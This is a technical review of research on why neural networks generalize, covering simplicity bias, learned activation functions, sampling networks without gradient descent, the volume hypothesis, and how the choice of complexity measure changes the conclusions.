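The final networks in the 2025 study had no more trainable parameters than ReLU networks, because the curve was frozen. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on transformers, argues that frozen curves are better viewed as settings tuned in advance than as extra capacity.

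But freezing the curve doesn't rule out extra capacity. The jagged curve with 50 kinks was also frozen, and it still let 32 units produce far more complicated lines. In the follow-up, transformers with learned curves also stayed accurate on some tasks at widths where standard ones failed. Teney and colleagues attribute this to a better match to the task, but add that it is equivalent to getting more capacity from a fixed number of parameters.

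One control in the 2025 paper is more worrying than Teney and colleagues suggest. They trained small networks to output Fashion-MNIST class numbers and varied how they learned the curve:

| Activation function | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 53.1% |
| Curve learned to reduce error on held-out data | 57.2% |
| Curve learned to reduce error on the training data | 56.7% |

A curve chosen only to help the network fit its training data gave 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained. Much of the gain on this task may therefore come from easier fitting, which could mean better trainability or more capacity. Teney and colleagues also kept the version of each network from the training step with the best validation accuracy, so the networks didn't all have the same training error.

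Capacity is a less convincing explanation for the results on tabular data. Tanh networks also closed the gap to decision trees once Teney and colleagues tuned one number per dataset, the constant α from their earlier study. Tuning α adds no kinks and doesn't change what a tanh network can represent. On a dataset of forest types, the learned curve also beat ReLU in networks of different widths, although a lack of capacity should matter less in wider networks. On the tabular datasets, networks with learned curves reached combinations of training and test accuracy that ReLU networks didn't.

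Ordinary tuning doesn't explain the gains either. Teney and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for ReLU and reused them for the learned curves, which favours ReLU. They ran the search for a curve several times and kept the best result, but this added little. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the average run gave 56.6% and the best 57.2%.

However, fitting the curve is itself a thorough way of tuning to one dataset, and the curves often failed on others. On the class-number task, Teney and colleagues tested each of the four curves on the other three image datasets. Only 4 of the 12 combinations beat ReLU, and accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on average, although they describe the outcome as positive transfer. The curve learned on SVHN raised accuracy on that dataset by 11.2 points but lowered it on MNIST by 15.7.

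This failure to transfer gives the mechanism claim some support. A fixed curve did better than ReLU on one target and worse on another, which looks like a crossover. If the curves mainly added useful capacity, they should have helped on most datasets. The crossover would be more convincing if someone had independently measured the complexity of the two targets.

The transformer study had a better-tuned baseline. Teney and colleagues chose the width, depth, learning rate and batch size of the standard transformer separately for each arithmetic or memory task, and then reused them. On nested sums with remainders, standard transformers fitted the training data perfectly but didn't reach perfect test accuracy, and learned curves fixed this. Most of these benefits disappeared on other tasks, where many of the learned architectures did worse than a standard transformer. On simple children's stories,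 the learned curves changed the accuracy of next-word prediction by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points. Standard transformers thus seem to suit language much better than arithmetic, but we can't tell from these accuracies how much of the difference is due to simplicity.

### Changing the bias of pretrained image models

All the image networks in the 2025 study were small and had no built-in knowledge of images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) used three CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Two were ResNets, and the third was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

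In the ResNets, Chang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that has an adjustable smoothness β. It is ordinary ReLU at β = 1 and smoother at lower values, so adjusting β can only strengthen the simplicity bias. In the vision transformer, they multiplied the scale of every layer normalization by a constant, which can strengthen the bias or, if the constant is above 1, weaken it. They then trained the models further on the task in question.

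To check the effect, they compared how strongly a model's output responds to coarse and fine patterns in an image. In the smaller ResNet, the ratio of the coarse response to the fine response rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as β fell from 1 to 0.6. In the vision transformer, it fell from 3.18 to 2.64 as the constant rose from 1 to 1.5. Total variation, which they adapted from Teney and colleagues, showed no consistent trend.

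A stronger simplicity bias usually helped the ResNets on natural images. At β = 0.7, the smaller ResNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newly collected versions of it rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. On iWildCam, a harder task where the networks identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, both ResNets did best with a milder change, at β = 0.9.

The vision transformer started with a stronger simplicity bias, and Chang and colleagues report that it did best on iWildCam when they weakened that bias slightly. Its average score rose from 35.3 to 36.7 at a constant of 1.1. But it also rose to 35.5 when they strengthened the bias with a constant of 0.9. On photographs from new locations, the scores at 0.9 and 1.2 were equal, and both were higher than at 1. The results are so inconsistent that the improvement at 1.1 could easily be noise.

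Higher complexity helped more clearly against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a model misclassify it. Under a standard attack called PGD, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 21.7% at a constant of 1 to 32.5% at 1.5. Chang and colleagues think that classifying such images needs a more complex boundary between the classes. Another possible explanation is that the model's gradients became less useful to PGD, which relies on them to find the most damaging change. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.6% over the same range.

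Chang and colleagues made their changes only after these models had been trained on an enormous number of images, and the further training used very small steps. The study therefore tests adjustments to already good models and provides little evidence about why networks generalize in the first place. Most of its effects are small, apart from those on adversarial attacks. The study does extend to larger models the finding that the best level of simplicity depends on the task and on how much bias the architecture already has.

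### How far the crossover supports the causal claim

These results contradict the universality claim, because networks with a weaker simplicity bias generalized better on some of the targets involving remainders and tables of records. A defender can't dismiss these targets as patternless, as they could the ones behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Remainders have a pattern, and people collect tables of records because they expect to learn something from them.

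The experiments with α are the most useful for the mechanism claim, because α doesn't change which functions the network can represent, and the best value of α moved with the target. Damage to training or feature learning wouldn't explain that shift. The experiments with learned curves cover more realistic tasks but are less controlled, since the curves can affect preference, capacity and ease of training together.

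The same experiments suggest that the level of complexity only partly explains how well a network generalizes. Sine-like curves suit calculating remainders and sharp steps suit data in tables, though both count as complex. A network with the wrong kind of complexity can do as badly as one that is too simple. The theory of kernel methods also suggests that the kind of complexity matters.

A more decisive experiment would widen a ReLU network until it could fit as many random labels in the same number of steps as a network with a learned activation function. Teney and colleagues don't report such a comparison. If the network with the learned function still did better on complex targets and worse on simple ones, a difference in capacity would be very unlikely to explain the results.

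## Sampling networks without gradient descent

Matching networks on training error, step counts and learning rates limits how much gradient descent can distort a comparison, but a method called guess-and-check removes gradient descent entirely. A researcher draws all of a network's weights at random, keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly, and measures the test accuracy of the networks that remain. Since none of these networks was trained, neither gradient descent nor training difficulty can explain how well or badly they generalize.

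Randomly sampled networks that fit the training data show how the prior over functions affects generalization without gradient descent. Suppose that out of a million random networks, 1,000 compute a function that fits the training data and is right on 95% of new examples. Another 10 compute a function that also fits but is right on only 60%, and the rest don't fit. The networks that fit are right on almost 95% of new examples on average, because the better function has 100 times the prior probability of the other.

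The drawback of guess-and-check is the number of networks it has to draw. If each network labelled images by coin flips, about one in 65,000 would fit 16 two-class examples, and about one in 4 billion would fit 32. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples by luck would take about 10^30 draws. Guess-and-check experiments therefore use tiny training sets, and much of the dispute about them is over whether their results hold for larger ones.

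### The volume hypothesis

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared guess-and-check with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step of gradient descent from a small batch of examples. The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could fit all the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but the sampled networks generalized about as well as the ones trained with SGD.

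To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill much more of the space of possible weights than those that generalize badly, so almost any method that finds a perfect fit will probably find one that generalizes well. For larger training sets, they used methods such as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time without computing gradients. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's, although Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the hypothesis. A search that improves a network step by step could have its own bias.

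Chiang and colleagues mainly compared networks with similar training losses. In a ReLU network that already classifies its training examples correctly, enlarging the weights lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any classification. They therefore rescaled every layer to a standard size before computing the loss, then compared sampled and trained networks whose losses fell within the same narrow range. In slides for a talk, they say that SGD would do "much much better" if networks weren't grouped by loss, because most sampled networks have higher losses. This is a large concession if the question is whether a typical sampled network generalizes as well as a typical trained one.

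### Gradient descent with better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the apparent tie arose because SGD was handicapped. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this kind of network, so its outputs are large too. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and training nearly stops, leaving small margins.

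They tested this with 2,000 LeNet networks for each method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller when a unit has more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. SGD therefore seems to lead to perfect fits that generalize unusually well.

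In the ReLU control in the 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, larger initial weights did little harm with cross-entropy loss. In the comparison of starting weights here, which also used cross-entropy, larger weights lowered test accuracy by about 13 points. The control is therefore less reassuring than it looked, and a fall in accuracy after enlarging the weights can come entirely from training.

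However, guess-and-check still scored far above the 50% expected by chance on this task. The experiment refutes the claim that SGD adds little, but most of the generalization occurred without SGD, since sampling alone gave about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which well-trained networks beat chance.

Chiang and colleagues found that wider sampled networks were more accurate than narrower ones with the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein object that normalizing by the size of the weights doesn't compare networks of different widths fairly, so they divided instead by an estimate of the fastest rate at which a network's output changes with its input. Wider sampled networks were then less accurate at the same loss. Averaging accuracy over all sampled networks avoids the choice of normalization. This average hardly changed with width, while the accuracy of networks trained with SGD clearly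 improved.

### Evidence from larger training sets

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using methods from physics. They treated a network's weights as the positions of particles and its training loss as energy, then simulated how the particles would move. This let them estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that share a given training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, the test accuracy with the most volume often matched or exceeded that of networks trained with SGD.

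*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, found something similar for points arranged in spirals. Among networks with zero training error, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

Yang and colleagues used 40 training points for a spiral task, 250 images for MNIST, 730 houses for a price-prediction task and 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the typical network at low loss scored about 76% and SGD about 68%. But the MNIST network had only 362 parameters for 250 training images. The advantage over SGD was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it had disappeared by a width of 1,000 units.

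### Counting networks with a random walk

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (June 2026) propose that the two sides disagree because they used different amounts of data. To test this, they needed to sample networks that fit hundreds of examples, far more than guess-and-check can manage.

They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings. The smallest of their three networks has 75,958 weights, so its number of settings has almost 23,000 digits. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If we knew g for every Q at perfect training accuracy, we'd know which test accuracy guess-and-check would most likely produce.

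The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy level, estimates g without listing the settings. It starts with the same estimate for every pair (A, Q) and repeats four steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights. Pakman and colleagues usually flipped between three and nine.
2. Compute the new network's training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′.
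3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates, and otherwise go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.

The third step makes the walk favor rare networks. If the algorithm estimates that 70% test accuracy is a thousand times more common than 75%, it always accepts a move from 70% to 75% but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand attempts. The fourth step corrects the estimates. A pair that the walk visits too often gets a higher estimate, so the algorithm accepts moves to it less often. When the visits are spread almost evenly, the algorithm clears the counts, replaces f with its square root and continues with smaller corrections. Pakman and colleagues started from f = e, about 2.718, and stopped after 17 reductions, when the logarithm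 of f had fallen to 2^(−17).

To save time, they divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They covered only the six highest levels of training accuracy and a band of test accuracies about ten points wide, which they placed around the peak by trial and error. The longest run still took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

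The base network has one convolutional layer and two ordinary layers. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights. The wider one doubles the width of a hidden layer and has 151,862. Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that adjusts continuous copies of the weights but computes outputs from their signs. In the table below, GD uses the whole training set for each step and SGD uses small batches. "Sampled" is the most common test accuracy among the weight settings that fit every training image. All figures are percentages.

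| Training images | Network | MNIST: sampled | GD | SGD | Fashion-MNIST: sampled | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
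| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Trained networks did better in every comparison, but their lead generally shrank as the training set grew. From 30 to 300 images, the lead shrank in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and training method. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four, although those four increases were small compared with the variation between training runs.

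Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data depends on how one measures it. With 30 MNIST images, the sampled base network had 38% of the above-chance accuracy of the one trained with gradient descent, and with 600 it had 83%. By this measure, the architecture accounts for most of the generalization once there is a moderate amount of data. But all methods get closer to 100% accuracy as data increase, which leaves less room for a gap. The sampled base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 MNIST images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So gradient descent's advantage shrank by both measures on Fashion-MNIST, but only by above-chance accuracy on MNIST.

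The number of training examples can't fully explain the dispute either. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks beat SGD with 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found that typical networks did worse than SGD by 6 to 15 points with 300. Pakman and colleagues used networks that were about 200 times larger and had binary weights, and Yang and colleagues required a low training loss, not just correct classifications. Networks with lower losses tend to have larger margins, and Chiang and colleagues had already noticed that sampled networks with lower losses generalized better.

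Width and depth may matter too, but the evidence is inconsistent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model whose layers are matrices multiplied together to reproduce a target matrix. It proves that guess-and-check generalizes worse as such a network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. But Pakman and colleagues found that the wider network did slightly better in five of six cases, and that depth had mixed effects.

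### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Two methods can have the same average accuracy even if they find quite different functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the methods in more detail by estimating how likely each was to find each function. They identified a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples.

For a function that fits the training data, the Bayesian posterior is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is also the probability that guess-and-check ends with that function. To estimate how likely SGD is to find each function, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The two probabilities correlated closely across several architectures, five optimizers,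 and data that included images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, and that the prior is the main reason why networks generalize, while settings such as the batch size have a secondary effect.

This close correlation is compatible with the 13-point gap that Peleg and Hein found, because the posterior probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. If sampling finds the best function 10% of the time and SGD finds it 30% of the time, the two probabilities look almost identical on such a scale, but the average accuracies can differ a lot. The correlation is good evidence that both methods avoid the vast majority of bad functions, but much weaker evidence that they do equally well among the good ones.

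The two studies also used different procedures. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training at the first perfect fit, which leaves SGD little time to increase the margins, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. For the Bayesian side, Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide random networks, rather than sampling real networks. With squared-error loss, this calculation gives more weight to functions whose outputs on the training examples are close to +1 or −1, a stricter requirement than having the right sign. Some of the benefit that Peleg and Hein attribute to SGD may therefore already be part of the Bayesian posterior that Mingard and colleagues calculated.

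### Volume and simplicity

If the volume hypothesis were true for all large training sets, random networks that fit the data would usually generalize, but not necessarily because they are simple. They would also usually generalize under a prior that favoured a few complex functions, if the target were one of them.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a hypothesis that links volume to flatness instead of simplicity. Under this hypothesis, a region is large if the weights can move far within it without raising the training loss, and such flat regions generalize better. The size of the training set also affects which regions are largest. The volume estimates by Pakman and colleagues don't distinguish this account from one based on simplicity.

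Pakman and colleagues nevertheless regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. Their argument, which draws on earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, starts from the probability p that a single random network computes the target function. The target fits any correctly labelled training set, so guess-and-check stops at the latest when it draws the target, which takes 1/p draws on average. It is therefore roughly as if the method chose from a class of only 1/p functions. By the finite-class bound, its test error with m training examples should be at most about

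ln(1/p)/m.

If simple functions have high prior probability and the target is simple, p is large and sampled networks generalize.

This works for any target with a large p, simple or not, as does the weighted bound in the theory above. Simplicity bias therefore gives the target a large volume only when the target is simple. If the target were complex, the same bias would make p small, and wrong functions would fill most of the volume.

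Pakman and colleagues add that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Part of this is convincing. Saying that sampled networks generalize because most networks that fit the data generalize just repeats the observation. They also point out that whether a function generalizes depends on the test data, while simplicity bias is a property of the network's prior. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, that prior alone can't explain success on the test data either.

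Pakman and colleagues also don't compute a complexity measure, which they would need to establish that the favoured functions are simple. They found that the range of likely test accuracies narrows as the training set grows, and suggest that probability is concentrating on a restricted set of functions. This is plausible, but those functions could be simple or complex. Mingard and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They found that the posterior favours functions with low complexity as well as low error. Researchers have also measured the prior directly on small Boolean systems.

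Peleg and Hein's depth experiments come closest to raising complexity without any training. Adding layers consistently made sampled networks less accurate, and training difficulty can't explain that. Because fewer of the deeper networks fit the training data by chance, Peleg and Hein infer that they compute more complex functions. But a network that gives nearly every image the same label will also rarely fit a training set with two classes, and Peleg and Hein mention that random networks can be biased toward constant predictions. Teney and colleagues also found that random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth. The extra layers may have made the functions either too complex or too simple for the task, since both would make a chance fit unlikely.

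## How the choice of complexity measure changes the result

Direct measurements don't always support Peleg and Hein's inference that deeper random networks compute more complex functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, gave random weights to ReLU networks with seven binary inputs and measured how well the resulting truth tables compressed. Networks with two hidden layers computed more complex tables than networks with none, but adding layers beyond the second made the tables simpler. These networks weren't given images, so the result doesn't refute the inference about digit classifiers. But a claim that an intervention raises complexity is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

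### What each measure counts

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures a string of symbols by splitting it into words, each ending as soon as it forms a pattern that hasn't appeared earlier in the string. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of its length. For a function, the string has to list the output on every input in some fixed order, so the measure suits small truth tables.

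Entropy depends only on the share p of outputs that are 1:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This measure is 1 when the predicted labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. It requires only a list of predictions, so it also works for image classifiers, but it ignores which inputs get which label.

Boolean expression length is the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues find the formula with a standard algorithm that writes every function as an OR of ANDs. The method works only for functions with few binary inputs.

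Average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output when flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs, so it needs discrete inputs. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have at least one differently labelled neighbour. In a truth table, a neighbour is an input that differs in one bit. For photographs, it is any image inside a small box around the original, so the researcher has to choose the size of the box and search it for one with a different label.

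Measuring a function's frequency content, as Teney and colleagues did to compare untrained networks, requires computing the function's output on a regular grid of inputs. This was easy for networks with two inputs, using a grid with 64 values per input. The same resolution for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, would require 64^3072 points, so researchers have to use partial versions of the measure on images.

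Effective degree comes from *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, published in May 2026. The researchers blend two examples in changing proportions,

x(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂,

and record the network's output as α goes from 0 to 1. They fit this record with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, standard curves that wiggle more as their degree k rises. If c_k is the coefficient of the curve of degree k, the effective degree is

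Σ k|c_k|,

averaged over many pairs of examples. A normalized version divides by Σ |c_k|. Coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.1 for degrees 0 to 3, for instance, give an effective degree of 0.8, or 0.5 after normalization.

The researchers prove that a polynomial in many variables keeps its degree along almost every straight path, so measuring along these paths loses less information than one might expect. Networks are not polynomials, so the proof only gives reason to hope that the method works for them too. The method's main attraction is that researchers can use it to compute effective degree for large pretrained networks, by blending images pixel by pixel and sentences through their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model).

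### Three small truth tables

A function of three bits can be written as the list of its outputs for the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. Copying the last bit gives 01010101. Parity, defined here as 1 when the number of 1s is odd, gives 01101001. AND, which is 1 only when all three bits are 1, gives 00000001.

Flipping the last bit always changes the first function's output and flipping another bit never does, so its average sensitivity is 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 3, the highest possible with three bits. AND's output changes if any bit of 111 is flipped. For each of the three inputs with two 1s, it changes only if the 0 is flipped, and for the other four inputs no single flip changes it. That makes 6 flips that change the output over 8 inputs, an average of 0.75.

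| Measure | Last bit | Parity | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ANDs and ORs in the formula | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Mean frequency | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 9 | 15 | 7.5 |

The Lempel-Ziv row is the least reliable. Mingard and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable even for strings of 16 or 32 symbols, and the strings here have only eight. Effective degree is missing because it needs values between the rows of a truth table, and there are none.

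Suppose an intervention makes a network learn parity instead of copying the last bit. Sensitivity triples and the formula grows from 0 to 11 operations, but entropy and the critical sample ratio don't change. A researcher who measured only entropy would report that the intervention hadn't changed complexity. If the intervention instead makes the network switch from AND to copying the last bit, entropy and sensitivity rise while the formula gets shorter. People could reasonably disagree about whether this switch increased complexity.

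A minor change in how mean frequency is calculated can reverse a ranking. Every truth table is a weighted sum of parities of groups of inputs, and the size of a group plays the role of frequency. AND mixes all seven non-empty groups of its three inputs in equal strength, so its mean frequency is 12/7 (about 1.7) if we leave out the constant part of the function. If we instead write the outputs as +1 and −1, square the strengths and count the constant part as frequency 0, mean frequency exactly equals average sensitivity. AND then scores 0.75, which is below the last bit's score of 1 under either convention.

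### Encodings and circular definitions

Parity's formula is the longest in the table because it may use only AND, OR and NOT. With seven inputs, it needs 64 groups of seven terms each, joined by 447 ANDs and ORs. If the formula could also use XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, six operations would be enough.

Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same problem with the order of the rows. Listing the inputs with an even number of 1s first turns parity into 00001111, which compresses very well. Mingard and colleagues reply that a strange ordering takes extra bits to specify, so it doesn't really make the function simpler. This is a good defence of numerical order against contrived alternatives, but it is weaker here because putting the inputs with an even number of 1s first takes only a short instruction.

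In algorithmic information theory, the lengths of a string's shortest descriptions in any two universal programming languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. But this constant can easily exceed 128 bits, the size of a whole truth table in the main Boolean experiments. Mingard and colleagues also review an argument that the bound fails for computable approximations, the only kind anyone can use in an experiment.

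Circularity is a more serious danger. If "simple" means "what networks learn first", then networks are biased toward simple functions by definition, and the simplicity explanation amounts to claiming that networks generalize because they learn what they learn. Few researchers openly define the word this way, but it is easy to start using it this way without noticing. Valle Pérez and colleagues noticed that their networks did well on some tables that had the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity but weren't random. They suggest that the networks' bias captures a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. They may well be right, since Lempel-Ziv misses many patterns. But if researchers fault the measure whenever a network's behavior doesn't match it, no result could count against the simplicity explanation.

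Switching measures after seeing the results is a version of the same mistake. In the weight-scale experiments, random networks never produced the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, although it compresses well. Average sensitivity seems to explain this. The pattern depends on two of its five inputs and its output changes whenever either flips, so its sensitivity is 2, which is closer to the 2.5 of a random table than to the 1 of a function that copies one input. However, networks generalized well on the seven-input version of parity, which has the highest possible sensitivity, so low sensitivity does not seem necessary for generalization. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the measure before they see which functions the networks learn.

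### Agreement on Boolean tables

Different complexity measures have mostly agreed when researchers computed them on the same Boolean functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 100 million sets of weights for a network with two hidden layers. The functions that came up most often were simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, expression length, the critical sample ratio, and a fourth measure that averages the effects of flipping one bit and two bits. The measures correlated with each other but differed in which regularities they detected.

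Entropy needs a separate check because networks may just be biased toward tables with mostly one label. Mingard and colleagues recall a proof that a single unit with random weights and no additive constant is equally likely to produce a table with any number of 1s. Since very few tables are lopsided, this is a strong bias toward low entropy. But Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained networks only on targets with an entropy of exactly 1. Test error still varied considerably between targets and was higher for those with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Their networks were therefore biased toward simpler patterns as well as toward lopsided labels.

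For the main intervention, Mingard and colleagues computed the prior over functions with Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy and expression length. By all three measures, networks with large initial weights were much closer to random tables than networks with small ones, so the rise in complexity is unlikely to be an artefact of Lempel-Ziv. But because all three measures rose together, we can't tell from the experiment which kind of complexity hurt generalization. An intervention that raised sensitivity while holding entropy fixed would be more informative.

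Mingard and colleagues said they knew of no such comparison on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used only the critical sample ratio and called it a rough estimate. Valle Pérez and colleagues had some success with it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where the labellings that random convolutional networks produced most often also had the lowest ratios. But this measure gives the same score to the parity function and to a function that returns the last bit of its input. On images, the score also depends on how the network labels pictures that aren't in the dataset.

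Complexity measures may agree less on images, since frequency content and total variation led to different conclusions about the models that Chang and colleagues altered. Higher complexity may well explain the accuracy losses in the image experiments with large initial weights, but one rough measure is weak evidence for that.

### Searching for a measure that predicts generalization

Before most of these interventions, researchers looked for the right measure by computing many candidates on many networks. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and used them to evaluate more than 40 measures. Some of these measures describe the trained weights instead of the function the network computes, so they are complexity measures in a looser sense.

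Besides comparing rankings, the study used a test borrowed from methods for inferring causes from observational data. For two networks, the test measures how much knowing which one is higher on the complexity measure helps predict which one has the larger gap between training and test accuracy, when up to two training settings, such as depth and learning rate, are already known. The final score is the lowest value over all choices of settings, so a measure that merely tracks depth scores near zero.

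Measures based on the sharpness of the loss did comparatively well, while many based on the size of the weights did badly, and some of those ranked networks in the wrong order. The test can detect a measure that is a proxy for one or two settings, but not one that is a proxy for something the experimenters didn't record. The experimenters also never set the value of any measure directly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) objected that averages can hide failures. For example, a measure that is right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about width averages 90%, but it can't explain why wider networks generalize better. The paper therefore judged each measure by its worst case across conditions. Every measure it tested failed badly under some conditions, including those with good averages.

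This standard seems about right for a causal explanation, though it is demanding for a tool that only has to be useful on average. If complexity determines test error, changing the network's width shouldn't reverse the relationship between them.

### Sharpness as a warning

Sharpness is how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It once looked like the best candidate for a general measure. Small training batches tend to lead to flatter (less sharp) solutions and better generalization. Flatness is also intuitively linked to simplicity, since a flat solution's weights can be stored less precisely and so take fewer bits to write down.

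One problem with sharpness is that the same function can be flat or sharp, depending on its weights. Consider two ReLU units in a chain, each with a weight of 1. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves every output the same. With a squared-error loss and a perfect fit, the total curvature of the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 2 to about 100. Adaptive sharpness is meant to correct for this by scaling the change made to each weight to that weight's size.

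*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* compares sharpness and its corrected form, adaptive sharpness, with effective degree on CIFAR-10 and on CLIP models fine-tuned for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Effective degree correlated most strongly with the generalization gap for a ResNet-18. On the CLIP models, both kinds of sharpness correlated negatively with the gap, so flatter networks had larger gaps. The paper cites a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that had already reported this reversal.

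Theory connects flatness to simple features in special cases. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) study training with noisy labels in networks with one hidden layer, certain smooth activation functions and at least as many input dimensions as training examples. They prove that with small enough steps, training reaches the flattest perfect fit, where all hidden units respond the same way as each other to any given training example.

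For example, suppose four units each cube their input sum, and their outputs must add up to 32. If every unit has an input sum of 2, each contributes 8. If only one unit contributes, its input sum must be about 3.17. Curvature is proportional to the total of the fourth powers of the input sums, which is 64 in the first case and about 102 in the second, so the equal split is flatter.

The result links flatness to one kind of simplicity, but it does not cover test error. Gatmiry and colleagues distinguish simplicity of features from flatness in weight space, and call it an open question whether the two are causally related in general.

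Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, propose counting the directions in which the loss curves unusually steeply, instead of measuring how steeply it curves. On points from three overlapping classes, a normally trained network had two such directions. Networks that started from a fit to random labels had more, and their boundaries between classes were visibly more intricate. Large initial weights made the boundary only slightly more complex. These results are evidence that bad starting points lead to complex functions, though only on datasets small enough to draw. The case for using the count to measure generalization rests partly on what they call the conventional wisdom that simple boundaries generalize better, which is the claim in dispute.

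Effective degree could still prove as unreliable as sharpness. For the ResNet-18 comparison, the researchers varied batch size, learning rate and weight decay over 27 combinations. The strongest weight decay was only 0.00001, so most of the variation probably came from batch size and learning rate, either of which could affect effective degree and the generalization gap separately. They also averaged the three random starts for each combination, though comparing them with each other would have been a better test. Finally, they report the best correlation among several versions of effective degree, as they do for sharpness.

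Mixup, which trains on blended images with blended labels, is a confounder because it changes both the typical gap and the scale of the measures. The paper therefore compares fine-tuned CLIP models only with others trained in the same way.

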